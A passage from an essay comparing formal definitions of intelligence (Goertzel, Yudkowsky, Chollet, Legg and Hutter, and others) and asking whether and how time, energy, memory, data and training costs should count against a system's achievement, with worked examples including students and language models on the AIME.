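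Hutter later found a method that searches through proofs and cuts the main multiplier to five. The exponential time doesn't disappear, but moves mostly into a start-up time that depends on the length of the proof. In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, who founded the mathematical theory behind AIXI's predictions, made the more practical suggestion that a searching machine should build new programs out of its solutions to old problems, since people don't start from scratch on each problem. If stored solutions shorten the program it is looking for by 20 bits, the limit on the search time falls about a million-fold.

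Levin also developed one of the earliest ways to account for computation. His measure of complexity, Kt, adds a program's length in bits to the base-2 logarithm of its running time, and takes the smallest total among the programs that produce a given result. Doubling the running time therefore adds as much to the total as lengthening the program by one bit.

### Goertzel's two measures

People and practical AI systems are not universal. They are fairly general, but they are much better at some things than at others. Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, adapted Legg and Hutter's formula to fit them. His first measure, pragmatic general intelligence, is

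Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × τ(T) × V(π, μ, g, T)

and his second, efficient pragmatic general intelligence, is

Π_eff(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × τ(T) × V(π, μ, g, T) × η(Q) / Q

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent |
| ν(μ) | How much weight environment μ gets |
| γ(g, μ) | How much weight goal g gets in that environment |
| T | The period during which the agent pursues the goal |
| τ(T) | 1 if a period of that length is a sensible one for judging the goal, and 0 if not |
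| V(π, μ, g, T) | How far the agent can expect to achieve the goal in that period |
| Q | The amount of computational resources the agent uses |
| η(Q) | The probability that it uses exactly that amount |

The first measure differs from Legg and Hutter's in three ways. It separates goals from environments. It lets the user choose the weights, whereas Legg and Hutter insisted on 2^(−K). And it scores performance on each goal over a natural time-scale, so it scores a chess player over a whole game rather than after two moves.

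Being free to choose the weights makes the measure more realistic but less objective. If ν put all its weight on chess, Deep Blue would get an excellent score. Goertzel and Monroe, in *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence*, concede that the result always depends on who defines the complexity measure. They add that much of intelligence may be finding the right language for describing the world, and the rest may be "mathematical crunching". The domino puzzle fits this view well.

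The second measure also accounts for Q, the resources the agent uses. For each goal, it multiplies the agent's expected achievement by the average value of 1/Q. Goertzel combines time, memory and energy in Q for simplicity, but which resources it should include is a separate question.

### Three agents

To see the effect of dividing by cost, suppose there are two goals, each with a weight of one half and one sensible period for judging it. Agent A searches exhaustively, agent B uses good heuristics, and agent C guesses. Each agent's score is the same on both goals, and its cost never changes.

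| Agent | Score on each goal | Cost per goal | Plain measure (Π) | Efficient measure (Π_eff) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (exhaustive search) | 1.0 | 10⁹ | 1.0 | 0.000000001 |
| B (heuristics) | 0.9 | 10³ | 0.9 | 0.0009 |
| C (guessing) | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A scores highest on the plain measure, by a narrow margin. On the efficient measure, B scores 900,000 times as high as A. This gap is roughly what people have in mind when they call exhaustive search unintelligent. But C, which fails almost completely, scores 11 times as high as B and ten million times as high as A on the same measure.

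This result is sometimes reasonable. Suppose that a score of 0.01 means a 1% chance of complete success, that C can tell when it has succeeded, and that it can try again as often as it likes. Then C needs about 100 guesses on average, at a total cost of 100, while B's cost per success is about 1,100. C therefore has the lowest cost per success, just as guessing is a good plan for a lock with only 100 combinations. The ratio is misleading when the agent gets only one chance, when nobody can check the answer, or when 0.01 means a very poor result that repetition won't improve. Most tasks that people regard as tests of intelligence meet at least one of these conditions.

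Easy goals also contribute far more to the efficient measure than hard ones. A specialist that achieves an easy goal perfectly using 1 unit of resources, but fails at a hard one, gets 0.5. An all-rounder that achieves both perfectly, using 10 units for the easy goal and a million for the hard one, gets 0.0500005. Its success at the hard goal, the more impressive achievement, adds only 0.0000005.

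Goertzel measures generality separately, as "intellectual breadth". This is calculated by dividing the agent's efficiency-weighted achievement in each context by the total, then taking the entropy of the resulting shares. The entropy is highest when the shares are equal, and with two equally weighted goals the maximum is one bit. Unfortunately, this measure also uses 1/Q. The specialist correctly gets 0 bits, but the all-rounder gets only about 0.0002, because nearly all of its total comes from the easy goal. Agent C gets the full bit because it does equally badly on both goals.

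### When costs vary

The formula has two further faults when a program uses different amounts of computation on different runs, as real programs do. The first comes from averaging 1/Q. Suppose an agent uses a million units on 99% of its runs and one unit on the other 1%. It uses about 990,000 units on average. Yet its average 1/Q is about 0.01, the same as for an agent that always uses 100 units, because the 1% of runs that finish in one unit contribute 99.99% of that average.

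The second fault is that the formula averages achievement separately from the cost, Q. Suppose the agent gives up and scores nothing on those low-Q runs but always succeeds on the high-Q runs. Its expected achievement is 0.99, and multiplying by the average of 1/Q gives about 0.0099. If we instead divide each score by the Q of the run that earned it, the average is about 0.00000099. The formula's result is about 10,000 times higher because the failed runs raise the average of 1/Q, which then multiplies the score from the successful runs. An agent could exploit this by giving up at once on one run in a hundred.

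Goertzel describes the measure in words as performance normalised by the effort spent on achieving each goal. That suggests he meant to match each score with the effort used to achieve it. If so, the error is in the notation and is easy to correct.

### Can the ratio be repaired?

Dividing the average score by the average cost fixes both faults that involve variable costs. The agent that sometimes gives up gets 0.99 divided by about 990,000, or one millionth, the same as if it never gave up. But agent C still wins, because its costs don't vary.

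A fixed budget works better. The examiner sets a limit on Q and counts only what the agent achieves within it. If A, B and C produce no results until they finish, C wins on any budget from 1 to 999, B wins from 1,000 to just under a billion, and A wins from a billion up. With no limit, this becomes the plain measure. Budgets are easy to understand and suit real tests, but the ranking depends on the budget, and the idea of intelligence doesn't determine what the budget should be.

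A definition could also set a minimum score and rank the agents that reach it by how few resources they use. A minimum of 0.5 removes C and ranks B first, while a minimum of 0.95 leaves only A. This suits tasks with a natural standard, such as proving a theorem or opening a lock. For other tasks the minimum is arbitrary, and an agent that narrowly misses it gets no more credit than one that never came close.

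Jiang (2026), in *CPR-IE*, keeps a single number but makes the cost count for much less. Leaving out a factor for how compactly a system represents its information, Jiang's formula is

P^β / [1 + ln(1 + T/T₀)]^γ

where P is the quality of the system's predictions, T is its use of resources, T₀ is a reference amount, and β and γ control how much quality and cost matter. If we treat the three agents' scores as P and set T₀, β and γ to 1, A gets 0.046, B gets 0.114 and C gets 0.006. That is a sensible order, and B's lead over A has shrunk from 900,000-fold to about two and a half.

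The ranking still depends on the exponents. A comes first when γ is below about 0.1, and C comes first when γ is above about 2.9. Jiang calls the formula a constructed way to represent efficiency and says it is not a definition of intelligence itself.

Goertzel suggested an alternative that avoids setting an exchange rate between achievement and resource use. He proposed treating low use of time, memory and energy as goals to balance against the others, and using Pareto comparison, in which one agent beats another only if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. An agent that scored 0.8 with a resource use of 10⁶ would lose to B, which scores higher and uses less. But none of A, B and C would beat another, because in any pair, the one that scores higher also uses more.

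The most informative version of this idea is a curve that shows how an agent's score rises as its computing budget grows. A single point can mislead, because many programs can trade time for quality. For instance, AlphaZero still beat Stockfish with a tenth of the thinking time, which we could not have learned from its results at full time. If one agent's curve lies above another's everywhere, it is the better agent on any reasonable view. If the curves cross, it seems we can't say which agent is more intelligent until we decide how much the computation it uses should count against it.

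### Yudkowsky's efficient cross-domain optimization

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), arrived at a similar definition by another route in 2008. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, begins with an agent's preferences. List all the possible outcomes from best to worst. Count those that are at least as good as the one the agent achieved, and divide by the total. The smaller the fraction, the smaller the target the agent has hit. Its optimization power, in bits, is

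−log₂ (number of outcomes at least as good ÷ number of possible outcomes)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of an agent that achieves the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight, or a quarter, are at least that good, so the agent has exerted two bits of optimisation. Twenty bits is enough to hit a target of about one in a million.

Opening a lock with 1,000 combinations takes about ten bits of optimization power, whether the person knows the right combination or tries them all. A reader of Yudkowsky's post complained that this measure leaves out the number of trials. The next day, Yudkowsky proposed dividing optimization power by the resources used. By that measure, someone who tries the combinations one by one averages about 0.02 bits per attempt, while someone who knows the right one gets ten.

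Yudkowsky's main example is natural selection. Evolution produced bees, beavers and people, so it has great optimization power and works in many domains. But it does this through vast numbers of real trials on living things. Yudkowsky cites the biologist Cynthia Kenyon's remark that a graduate student can do things in an hour that evolution couldn't do in a billion years. The student thinks about whole classes of possibilities at once and rules most of them out, much as the colour argument rules out every arrangement of dominoes, so she doesn't have to imagine quadrillions of experiments. Yudkowsky therefore rates evolution as extremely stupid by human standards.

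Someone might object that evolution must be efficient because it produced efficient human brains. Yudkowsky replies that this confuses a designer with its product. Deep Blue's programmers, for example, were not superhuman chess players. Comparing evolution with the student's hour is still a little unfair to evolution, because that hour comes after years of education and relies on a brain that took evolution a very long time to produce. Whether to count her education and the evolution of her brain is again a question about what belongs in Q.

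Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which requires a system to work across domains as well as efficiently. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but neither can do the other's job. A person can watch both and build a dam with a honeycomb structure. Like the bee, Deep Blue was limited to one domain. If Kasparov had been free to win by any means, he could have knocked the computer off the table, and Deep Blue could not have foreseen or prevented this.

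Yudkowsky did not say how to weight the domains. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?*, which adopted "optimization power divided by resources used" as a working definition in 2013, suggests a standard distribution of preferences and environments with a penalty for using resources. It cites Goertzel's efficient measure as a similar idea.

### Why bits per resource also favours guessing

Yudkowsky's ratio shares the main fault of Goertzel's. Suppose an agent picks at random from a very large number of possible outcomes. Its pick lands in the best half of them half the time, in the best quarter a quarter of the time, and so on, which averages about 1.4 bits. Keeping the best of a million random picks scores about 21 bits. If each pick takes the same amount of computation, the agent that stopped after one pick gets about 70,000 times as many bits per pick, although its result is usually mediocre. The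 logarithm worsens the problem, because doubling the length of a random search adds only one bit.

A natural repair is to subtract the score that random search would get with the same number of tries. A player who hits a one-in-a-trillion target scores about 40 bits. If that took 1,000 tries, random search would have scored about 11, so the player is 29 bits ahead. Random search gets zero on average, however long it runs. The penalty grows with the logarithm of the number of tries, much as the penalty in Levin's Kt grows with the logarithm of running time. The measure is also close to Newell and Simon's idea of intelligence as a reduction in search. Its weakness is that it needs a common unit for a try, and there isn't one for AlphaZero and a grandmaster, even though both play chess.

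Optimization power has problems even before it is divided by the resources used. It depends on what would probably have happened without the agent, which can be hard to specify. It also ignores how much better one outcome is than another. In the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one reader imagines two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Pressing the first counts as vastly more optimization, although both are equally easy to press. The measure describes what happened, but working out how much of that was the agent's doing takes further information about the situation.

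### Tests with a clock

All the proposals so far calculate a cost and then combine it with a score. In 2010, José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe instead proposed a test in which time passes while the subject thinks. They wanted it to work for people, animals and machines. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) adds extraterrestrial life to the list.

Hernández-Orallo's earlier C-Test used Levin's Kt to grade questions. Its subjects complete series of letters such as a, d, g, j, where the next letter is m and the complexity is 9. A harder series, a, a, z, c, y, e, x, continues with g and has a complexity of 12. Because Kt includes running time, the difficulty of each question is computable, but the test doesn't penalize subjects for how much they think. Legg and Hutter described the C-Test as the only formal definition they knew of that had produced a usable test,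 but objected that its subjects only watch patterns and never act on anything.

The newer test puts the subject in an interactive environment. It can stop at any moment, but its result is more accurate the longer it runs. According to *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013), the speed of interaction adapts to the subject's performance. The result reflects how far the subject gets as the environments become more complex and faster, rather than an average over all environments.

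Accounting for time in an intelligence test is not simple. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) considers giving every subject the same amount of physical time in each environment. A fast agent could then act at random at first, gather many observations, and use them for the rest of the period. But if the test moves on after only a few interactions, many subjects never have a chance to find the pattern. One way around this is to let the test adapt its difficulty and speed.

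The adaptive test handles the three agents better than a ratio does. Agent C gains nothing from being quick unless it can also cope with harder environments, and A has to produce its answers before the environment moves on. But the test measures elapsed time, not computation. If A spread its billion steps over a million processors, it might answer as quickly as B, and the two would then get the same score. The same program would also score higher on a faster computer.

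The idea has not yet produced a test that ranks people and machines convincingly. Researchers built a prototype test and used it to compare AI algorithms with humans, giving both the same exercises through different interfaces. *On the universality of cognitive tests* concludes that the prototype may well be universal but "does not measure intelligence properly".

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) counts memory instead, defining "intelligence density" as, roughly, the number of genuinely different things a system can do per bit of its description. Block's table scores almost zero because its description is as long as its list of replies. Levesque's addition pamphlet scores very high, since a few pages can produce any number of different sums. But the measure, like Shieber's limit on storage, ignores running time, so exhaustive search can also get a high score.

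## Which costs should count?

Goertzel's Q combines time, memory and energy into one number, which obscures the choice of how much each should count. That choice often decides the ranking, because a system can use little of one resource and a lot of another, and people and computers tend to waste different resources. An exam that both have taken shows how much the ranking depends on this choice.

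### A student and a computer take the same exam

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) gives strong high-school students three hours to solve 15 problems. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so three hours of thinking uses 60 watt-hours (Wh), roughly enough to charge a laptop. A student who solves 12 of the problems, which is an excellent result, uses 5 Wh per correct answer.

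Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, gave the 2025 and 2026 papers to language models that anyone can download, and metered the chips they ran on. Among the 29 set-ups that got at least 80% right, a correct answer took between 1.5 Wh, for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and 50 Wh, for the Chinese model GLM-4.7. The student beats some of these models on energy and loses to others. Other resources give clearer verdicts, but they disagree:

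| Resource | Student | AI model | More frugal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per problem | 12 minutes | 3 to 8 minutes at most | Model |
| Energy per correct answer | 5 Wh | 1.5 to 50 Wh | Depends on the model |
| Memory | 59 to 590 terabytes | Less than 0.1 terabytes | Model |
| Money per correct answer | $5 | A few cents | Model |
| Words heard or read beforehand | 1.3 billion at most | Trillions | Student |

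Yang and Armour cut off each answer at about 32,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. Running on one question at a time, the seven set-ups they tested produced 71 to 190 tokens a second, so even the longest answers would take only three to eight minutes.

The memory estimate for the brain comes from *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025), which multiplies the number of connections between neurons by the 4.7 bits that each may store. Gpt-oss-120b ran on a card with 96 gigabytes of memory. The paper treats the brain's huge memory as an advantage, and for most purposes it is. But if memory counts as a cost, as it does in Goertzel's Q, the brain's memory cost is at least 600 times that of gpt-oss-120b.

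To compare the costs in money, suppose the student earns $20 an hour and electricity costs 20 cents a kilowatt-hour. The student costs $5 per correct answer, while the model's 50 Wh of electricity costs one cent. The chips cost more than the power they use, but even if they raised the model's cost twentyfold, the total would be 20 cents.

A student learns from far less language data than a large language model does. Someone who listened to speech at 200 words a minute for 16 hours a day would hear about 1.3 billion words by age 18, which is more than anyone actually hears. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. At Olin-Ammentorp's rate of two tokens to a word, that is 7.5 trillion words, or about 6,000 times as many. Children also learn from what they see and touch, so a count of words leaves out much of their data.

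The only action an exam requires is writing down the answers, but in an unfamiliar game or a laboratory, the number of moves or experiments may matter more than anything in the table.

### Energy depends on where the meter is

The common claim that the brain is many orders of magnitude more energy-efficient than artificial networks, repeated in *Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain* (2026), no longer seems true for producing text. A person who speaks 200 words a minute on a 20-watt brain uses 6 joules a word, and Olin-Ammentorp found that 12 language models running on Nvidia chips typically used less than that per word. In *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026), a response to a hard problem took 4,625 joules on average, about what a brain uses in four minutes, and an ordinary chat response took about a twenty-fifth as much.

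These comparisons are rough. They count a word of small talk the same as a word of a proof, and a speaker's brain also uses energy to see, balance and breathe. Olin-Ammentorp includes all the brain's energy because nobody can switch those functions off.

The models also owe much of their efficiency to serving many users at once. Moving a model's parameters out of memory takes a lot of energy, and a busy server spreads that energy over many users' questions, which a brain can't do. Yang and Armour found that answering one question at a time took, on average, 6.6 times as much energy per token. The most efficient model they tested this way used 9.8 joules per token, so a 32,000-token answer would take 87 Wh, more than the student's brain uses in the whole exam.

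The comparison also depends on which parts we count. Yang and Armour measured only the chips, and they cite Google's finding that a whole data centre uses about 1.7 times as much. Counting the whole data centre would raise the models' range to between 2.6 and 85 Wh. If we count the student's whole body, at about 100 watts, the student's figure rises from 5 Wh to 25 Wh.

Which of two machines uses less energy can depend on which parts you count. Yang and Armour found that Nvidia's GB10, a small desktop system, used 39% less energy than a workstation card when they counted only its graphics processor, but 3% more when they also counted the rest of the package, including the memory. The GB10 also took much longer to finish.

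Token counts are a poor substitute for measured energy use. Ranking by tokens put 18% to 24% of pairs in the wrong order for energy, and two Gemma models that produced almost the same number of tokens differed 23-fold in energy use. Yang and Armour did not divide scores by energy, because the ratio can favour models that use little energy but are seldom right, which is how the guesser won on Goertzel's measure. They used Pareto comparison instead, which kept only 21 of 82 set-ups.

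### Chollet's answer: knowledge and data

In 2019 François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued that the costs to count are built-in knowledge and experience. Developers can make a system good at almost any single task by programming in the answers or training it on enough examples. ARC Prize, an organisation that runs tests based on Chollet's ideas, says developers can "buy" skill this way. Chollet wanted to measure what a system can learn without such help, so he defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much new skill a system gains from given amounts of built-in knowledge and experience.

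With the subscripts removed, his formula is

I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)]

Every share in the formula is a share of the task's solution, which means the shortest program that performs the task well enough.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | Skill threshold: the level of skill the system must reach |
| GD | Generalization difficulty: the share of the solution that the practice examples do not give away |
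| P | Priors: the share the system already has before it practises |
| E | Experience: the share that practice supplies |
| C and p(C) | A curriculum, meaning one possible course of practice, and its probability |
| ω | The task's weight, which also puts skill at different tasks on a common scale |

Generalization difficulty (GD) measures how much of a test's solution is left unexplained by the simplest program that handles every practice example perfectly. If the test only repeats the practice examples, that program also solves the test, so GD is zero and the system gets no credit for passing.

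E includes only information that is relevant to the task and new to the system. Seeing a fact again adds nothing to E unless the system has forgotten it, in which case the fact is counted a second time.

The sum includes only the curricula that bring the system up to the threshold, so a system that saves resources by guessing scores zero if it never reaches the threshold.

Suppose three systems try to learn two new games. Each game's solution is 100 bits long, each system has one curriculum, and ω × θ is 1. Each system's P, E and GD are the same for both games, except that the handmade program cannot learn the second game.

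| System | P | E | GD | First game | Second game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handmade program | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Data-hungry learner | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Quick learner | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

All three play the first game well enough, so an ordinary test would rate them equally. Programmers supplied 80 of the 100 bits to the handmade program, which gets little credit for using them. The data-hungry learner's long practice lowers its score both by raising E and by reducing GD to 0.2, since it has practised most of the situations it will meet.

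The formula does not include computation. If the quick learner searched through programs, starting with those its built-in knowledge favours, it would still score 1.25 even if finding a good one took longer than the age of the universe. Chollet's core measure therefore does not penalise brute-force search inside the machine. It does penalise trial and error in the world, because every informative trial counts as experience.

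Chollet deliberately left out the computation needed to find a solution or to run it, as well as time, energy and the risk involved in gathering experience, though he noted that one could count these too. Which of them matters depends on the setting. He also suggested that a system that needs little information will often save energy and avoid risk. That is plausible for an animal learning which snakes are dangerous, since each extra lesson takes effort and might kill it, but much less so for a computer, which can use a great deal of energy processing just three examples.

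Taken literally, the formula can also give a learner a lower score for finding the shortest solution. A deterministic computation cannot produce information, in Kolmogorov's sense, that was not already in its program or data. A deterministic learner that finds the shortest solution must therefore have got all 100 bits from its priors and experience. That makes P + E at least 1, so the quick learner would score at most 0.5. It can score 1.25 only if it reaches the threshold with a longer program.

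Nobody can calculate these shares exactly, because they depend on Kolmogorov complexity. Chollet's practical substitute was a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle comes with only a few examples, and the set relies on a short list of basic ideas that people seem to have from birth or soon after.

A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, asks what efficiency means in it. The question matters because writers easily slip from one meaning to another. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) credits Chollet with drawing attention to data efficiency, then says that an analysis of cost and performance validates the insight, since systems with similar accuracy can differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency. But a system that is cheap to run may have needed an enormous amount of training data, so a difference in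 running costs is weak evidence of which system learned more from less data.

### Should the bill include training?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended AI's energy use by saying that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human" (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by Sam Altman*). The comparison is fair in principle. A human body running at 100 watts uses about 22 million watt-hours in 25 years, which Olin-Ammentorp equates with training a language model of 10 billion parameters. Training the largest models takes billions of watt-hours, and one billion would sustain about 46 people to the age of 25.

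But a person and a model can spread their training energy over very different amounts of work. If training takes F watt-hours, each answer takes c, and the system gives n answers, the energy per answer is F/n + c. Suppose a model takes a billion Wh to train and 2 Wh to answer a question. A person uses 22 million Wh by age 25, and then spends 12 minutes on each question, during which the whole body uses 20 Wh. That person could answer 400,000 questions in a 40-year career of 2,000 working hours a year.

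| Answers needed | Model (Wh per answer) | People (Wh per answer) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 billion | 22 million |
| 400,000 | 2,502 | 75 |
| 13.7 million | 75 | 75 |
| 1 billion | 3 | 75 |

The model is ten times as efficient as the people if we ignore training, but including it makes the people more efficient up to about 13.7 million answers. The people's figure stops falling at 75 because the next 400,000 answers require another person, who has to grow up first, whereas copying a trained model takes almost no resources. Altman applies the same arithmetic to money. Long Yue, writing on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn in 2026, reports him as saying that a modest profit on trillions of dollars of revenue would pay for training large models.

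Dividing the training cost among all the answers a model gives is useful for planning a business, but it is a strange way to measure intelligence. If customers ask twice as many questions, the training cost per answer halves, although the model has not changed.

Evolution took billions of years to produce the human brain. If we count that time against human efficiency, we should count much of it against machines too, because people with evolved brains designed the chips and wrote most of the text that language models learn from.

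Evolution counts for little under Chollet's definition, because he includes the knowledge that a system inherits but not the effort of acquiring it. The human genome has about three billion letters, each worth at most two bits, so it can hold at most about 750 megabytes. P, his term for prior knowledge, includes only the part that helps with the task.

His formula adds prior knowledge and experience together, so it matters less which of the two a network's training is treated as. The choice still matters if the network forgets. If we start measuring after training, the formula counts only what the network has retained from it. If we start before training, the formula also counts every useful fact that the network forgot and had to learn again.

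Yudkowsky's warning about confusing a designer with its product suggests counting the resources each one uses separately. Evolution is a wasteful process that produced efficient brains. Similarly, the 24 years of Stockfish's computing that went into the searchless chess network do not make the network a slow player.

We should therefore say which system we are judging before we add up its costs. If we are judging the finished network, we should count what it uses to answer. If we are judging the process that trained it, we should count the data and computation used in training, and judge the process by the networks it produces. It is a mistake to mix the two, for example by crediting a network with everything it can do while ignoring how much its designers built in. If we counted only what a system uses to answer, Levesque's Book A, the impossible table of every sum, would look very clever.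 Chollet includes P to prevent this mistake.

### Can we put prices on resources?

A system that uses more memory but less time than its rival is hard to rank unless we know how much memory is worth one second of time. Economists use prices to make such comparisons. When Yudkowsky proposed dividing optimization power by resources used, the economist Robin Hanson objected that the division made little sense. He recommended a production function, which describes how a system's output on a task depends on each of its inputs.

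Yudkowsky (2008), in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, admitted that dividing optimization by resources was "very naive". He imagined one mind that achieves 40 bits of optimization with a trillion operations and another that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. The ratios are equal, but the second mind is probably much better designed.

A comparison with random search supports him. If each operation were one random try, a trillion tries would produce about 41 bits and two trillion about 42. The first mind would have done no better than chance, while the second would have beaten chance by 38 bits.

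A production function would show how much extra output a mind gets from a little more memory or time. Yudkowsky replied that this still divides output by resources, but uses small changes in each. He also doubted that the inputs and outputs of thought are interchangeable enough for this calculation. One unit of computing power is as good as another, but a writer who draws on a thousand memories for an essay can't swap one memory for another. A second copy of the essay also adds almost no value.

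Valuing the output is also difficult. A reader of the post described a program that must output ten million bits in which no two adjacent bits are the same. Only two sequences qualify, so the program achieves 9,999,999 bits by Yudkowsky's measure, though a few lines of code can do it almost instantly. A pleasant song of the same length would count for fewer bits because many more sequences would qualify, yet it is far harder to write. Yudkowsky answered that the first task looks easy because the person thinking about it has already found the pattern and scarcely noticed the effort, so even this small example leaves out some of the work.

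He considered two sources of prices. One is the market, but he complained that this "just palms off the problem of valuation on hedge funds". Market prices also can't help measure the intelligence of a whole economy, because that economy sets them. And they change for reasons unrelated to intelligence, so a program could count as twice as intelligent just because the price of chips halved.

The other place to look is inside the mind. Steve Omohundro pointed out that a well-designed AI would shift computing power between tasks until a little more would be equally useful in each. We could then infer from the system's choices how it values each resource. But suppose it treats one unit of memory as worth two units of processing. Memory may be twice as valuable, or the system may be using its processor half as well as it could. We can't tell which without already knowing how well designed the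 system is, which is what we were trying to find out.

Yudkowsky concluded that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. This covers his main example, in which he argued that human engineers given 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments would far outdo biology. But it cannot rank a student who needs less data against a model that needs less time.

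Another comment on the post defines a resource by its opportunity cost. Something is a resource for an agent only if it could serve several goals and using it for one makes it unavailable for the others. This helps explain why nobody can write a universal list of costs. A minute is a resource for a student in an exam, who could spend it on another problem, but not for evolution, which has no other use for it.

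### Useful information per joule

Energy offers a way to avoid markets, because a joule is the same everywhere. Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, proposes to measure how efficiently a system learns as

I_eff = ΔC_u / W_diss

Here W_diss is the work the system dissipates while it learns, mostly as heat. C_u is the useful information in its internal state, meaning information that helps it predict or control whatever matters to its goals and that its recent observations do not already provide. ΔC_u is the amount of useful information the system gains. The usefulness condition is meant to exclude crystals, hurricanes and large random tables, which all contain plenty of structure.

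Djordjevic illustrates the formula with a simple task. In each of eight rounds, an agent sees two bits. One shows which action is correct, and the other is noise.

| Agent | Bits stored | Useful bits | Energy used | Efficiency | Adaptive reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns the rule | 1 | 1 | 16 | 0.063 | 1.00 |
| Memorises every case | 2 | 1 | 24 | 0.042 | 0.54 |
| Memorises the noise | 1 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

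The unit of energy is the theoretical minimum needed to erase one bit, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Adaptive reach measures how well the agents perform across 1,000 other environments with different amounts of noise.

The agent that learned the rule is 50% more efficient than the one that memorised every case, although both choose correctly every time in training. But this difference follows directly from the assumption that the rule-learner erases two bits a round and the memoriser erases three. Adaptive reach is a more convincing way to distinguish them, and it does not depend on energy.

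Djordjevic keeps reach and efficiency separate instead of combining them in one score. This avoids an absurd result for a trained system that has stopped learning, which may still be highly capable but has an efficiency of zero because it gains no new information. A system whose designers built in all its knowledge also has an efficiency of zero, which is close to Chollet's view that built-in knowledge should earn no credit.

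Joules have a drawback too, because the energy used depends on the hardware as well as the program. Yang and Armour ran the same models on four machines and found that energy use ranged from about half to 2.2 times that of a reference card. The models' ranking by energy use hardly changed, though, so joules work well for comparing programs on the same machine. They are much less informative for comparing a brain with a chip, because both the hardware and the program differ.

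Even if researchers agreed to measure efficiency per joule, they would still have to decide what to count per joule. Djordjevic lists recent proposals that use everything a system has learned, its control over future events, or its score on a behavioural test.

### Chen's case against learning efficiency

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, asks whether learning efficiency could serve as a single definition of intelligence for both people and AI. He sees the appeal, because we tend to call children gifted for learning fast rather than for knowing a lot, and because a measure of learning would reduce the advantage of companies with the most data. But he rejects it in favour of a definition that combines the ability to predict the future with the ability to benefit from those predictions.

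Some of Chen's objections do not apply to Chollet's definition. Chen says that it assumes unlimited data and computing power. Chollet's formula does not count computing power, but it puts experience in the denominator, so every useful piece of data lowers the score. Chen also worries that AI systems would count as far more intelligent than people because they can memorise hundreds of thousands of items in a short time. But a test of memorised items has a generalization difficulty of zero, so Chollet would give no credit for passing it.

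Chen's point about learning curves is harder to answer. One student may learn quickly at first and slow down after mastering 90% of a subject, while another starts slowly and is faster at the end. Chollet compares them at a threshold, but a different threshold could reverse their order, and the idea of intelligence doesn't determine where the threshold should be.

His best objection is that if intelligence is learning efficiency, people seem to become less intelligent as they grow up, since many studies have found that children learn better than adults. A defender could reply that children are better only at some things, such as picking up a language, and that an average over many tasks might favour adults. But adults learn many subjects quickly because they already know a great deal, and Chollet's formula counts that knowledge as a cost. Learning efficiency may well peak in childhood once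 that knowledge is subtracted, yet few people would call a bright seven-year-old more intelligent than the physicist she becomes.

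## Is efficiency part of intelligence at all?

It is hard to decide how much each resource should count and where to set thresholds, but neither problem would matter if the definition of intelligence left out the resources that thinking uses. Legg and Hutter considered adding resource limits to their definition and decided against it. Other researchers think intelligence exists only because resources are limited, and a third group treats efficiency as useful to an intelligent system but not as part of intelligence.

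### The case for leaving cost out

Legg and Hutter surveyed earlier definitions of intelligence and found several that included limits. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, defined intelligence as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. Legg and Hutter thought such additions were "either superfluous, or wrong".

If limits on computation are unavoidable, every real system already works within them, so a definition of intelligence does not need to mention them. If they are avoidable, suppose somebody discovers a kind of computing vastly more powerful than today's. It would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent just because they did not need to be efficient.

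Legg and Hutter also imagine a rat that can learn and solve problems as well as a person. A rat's brain weighs about 2 grams and a person's about 1,400, so dividing achievement by brain weight would make the rat 700 times as intelligent as the person. Nobody would say it was, though we might admire the design of a brain that fits so much ability into so little tissue.

A reader of Yudkowsky's 2008 proposal made the same point about computers. If a supercomputer thinks as well as a third grader, and a phone with a thousandth of the resources thinks as well as a second grader, people will call the supercomputer more intelligent, even though the phone has far more ability relative to its resources.

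Legg and Hutter accept that a lookup table like Block's could count as intelligent. If a machine can solve a huge range of problems, they "simply do not care" whether it uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. They treat understanding the same way. If it improves a system's performance, their measure already reflects it, and if it has no measurable effect, they are not sure how anyone could define it.

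They do care about efficiency as an engineering aim, and say that a key goal of AI is to get the most intelligence from each unit of computation. That phrase only makes sense if intelligence and computation are separate quantities. If intelligence were already achievement divided by computation, "intelligence per unit of computation" would divide by computation twice.

The weak part of their argument is the claim that limits are superfluous. All real systems have limits, but those limits differ. Engineers might be able to build two agents that make identical choices, one in a second and the other in a year. Legg and Hutter's formula would give both the same score, because its environments wait for the agent to act. A rule about time would separate the two, so it would not be superfluous.

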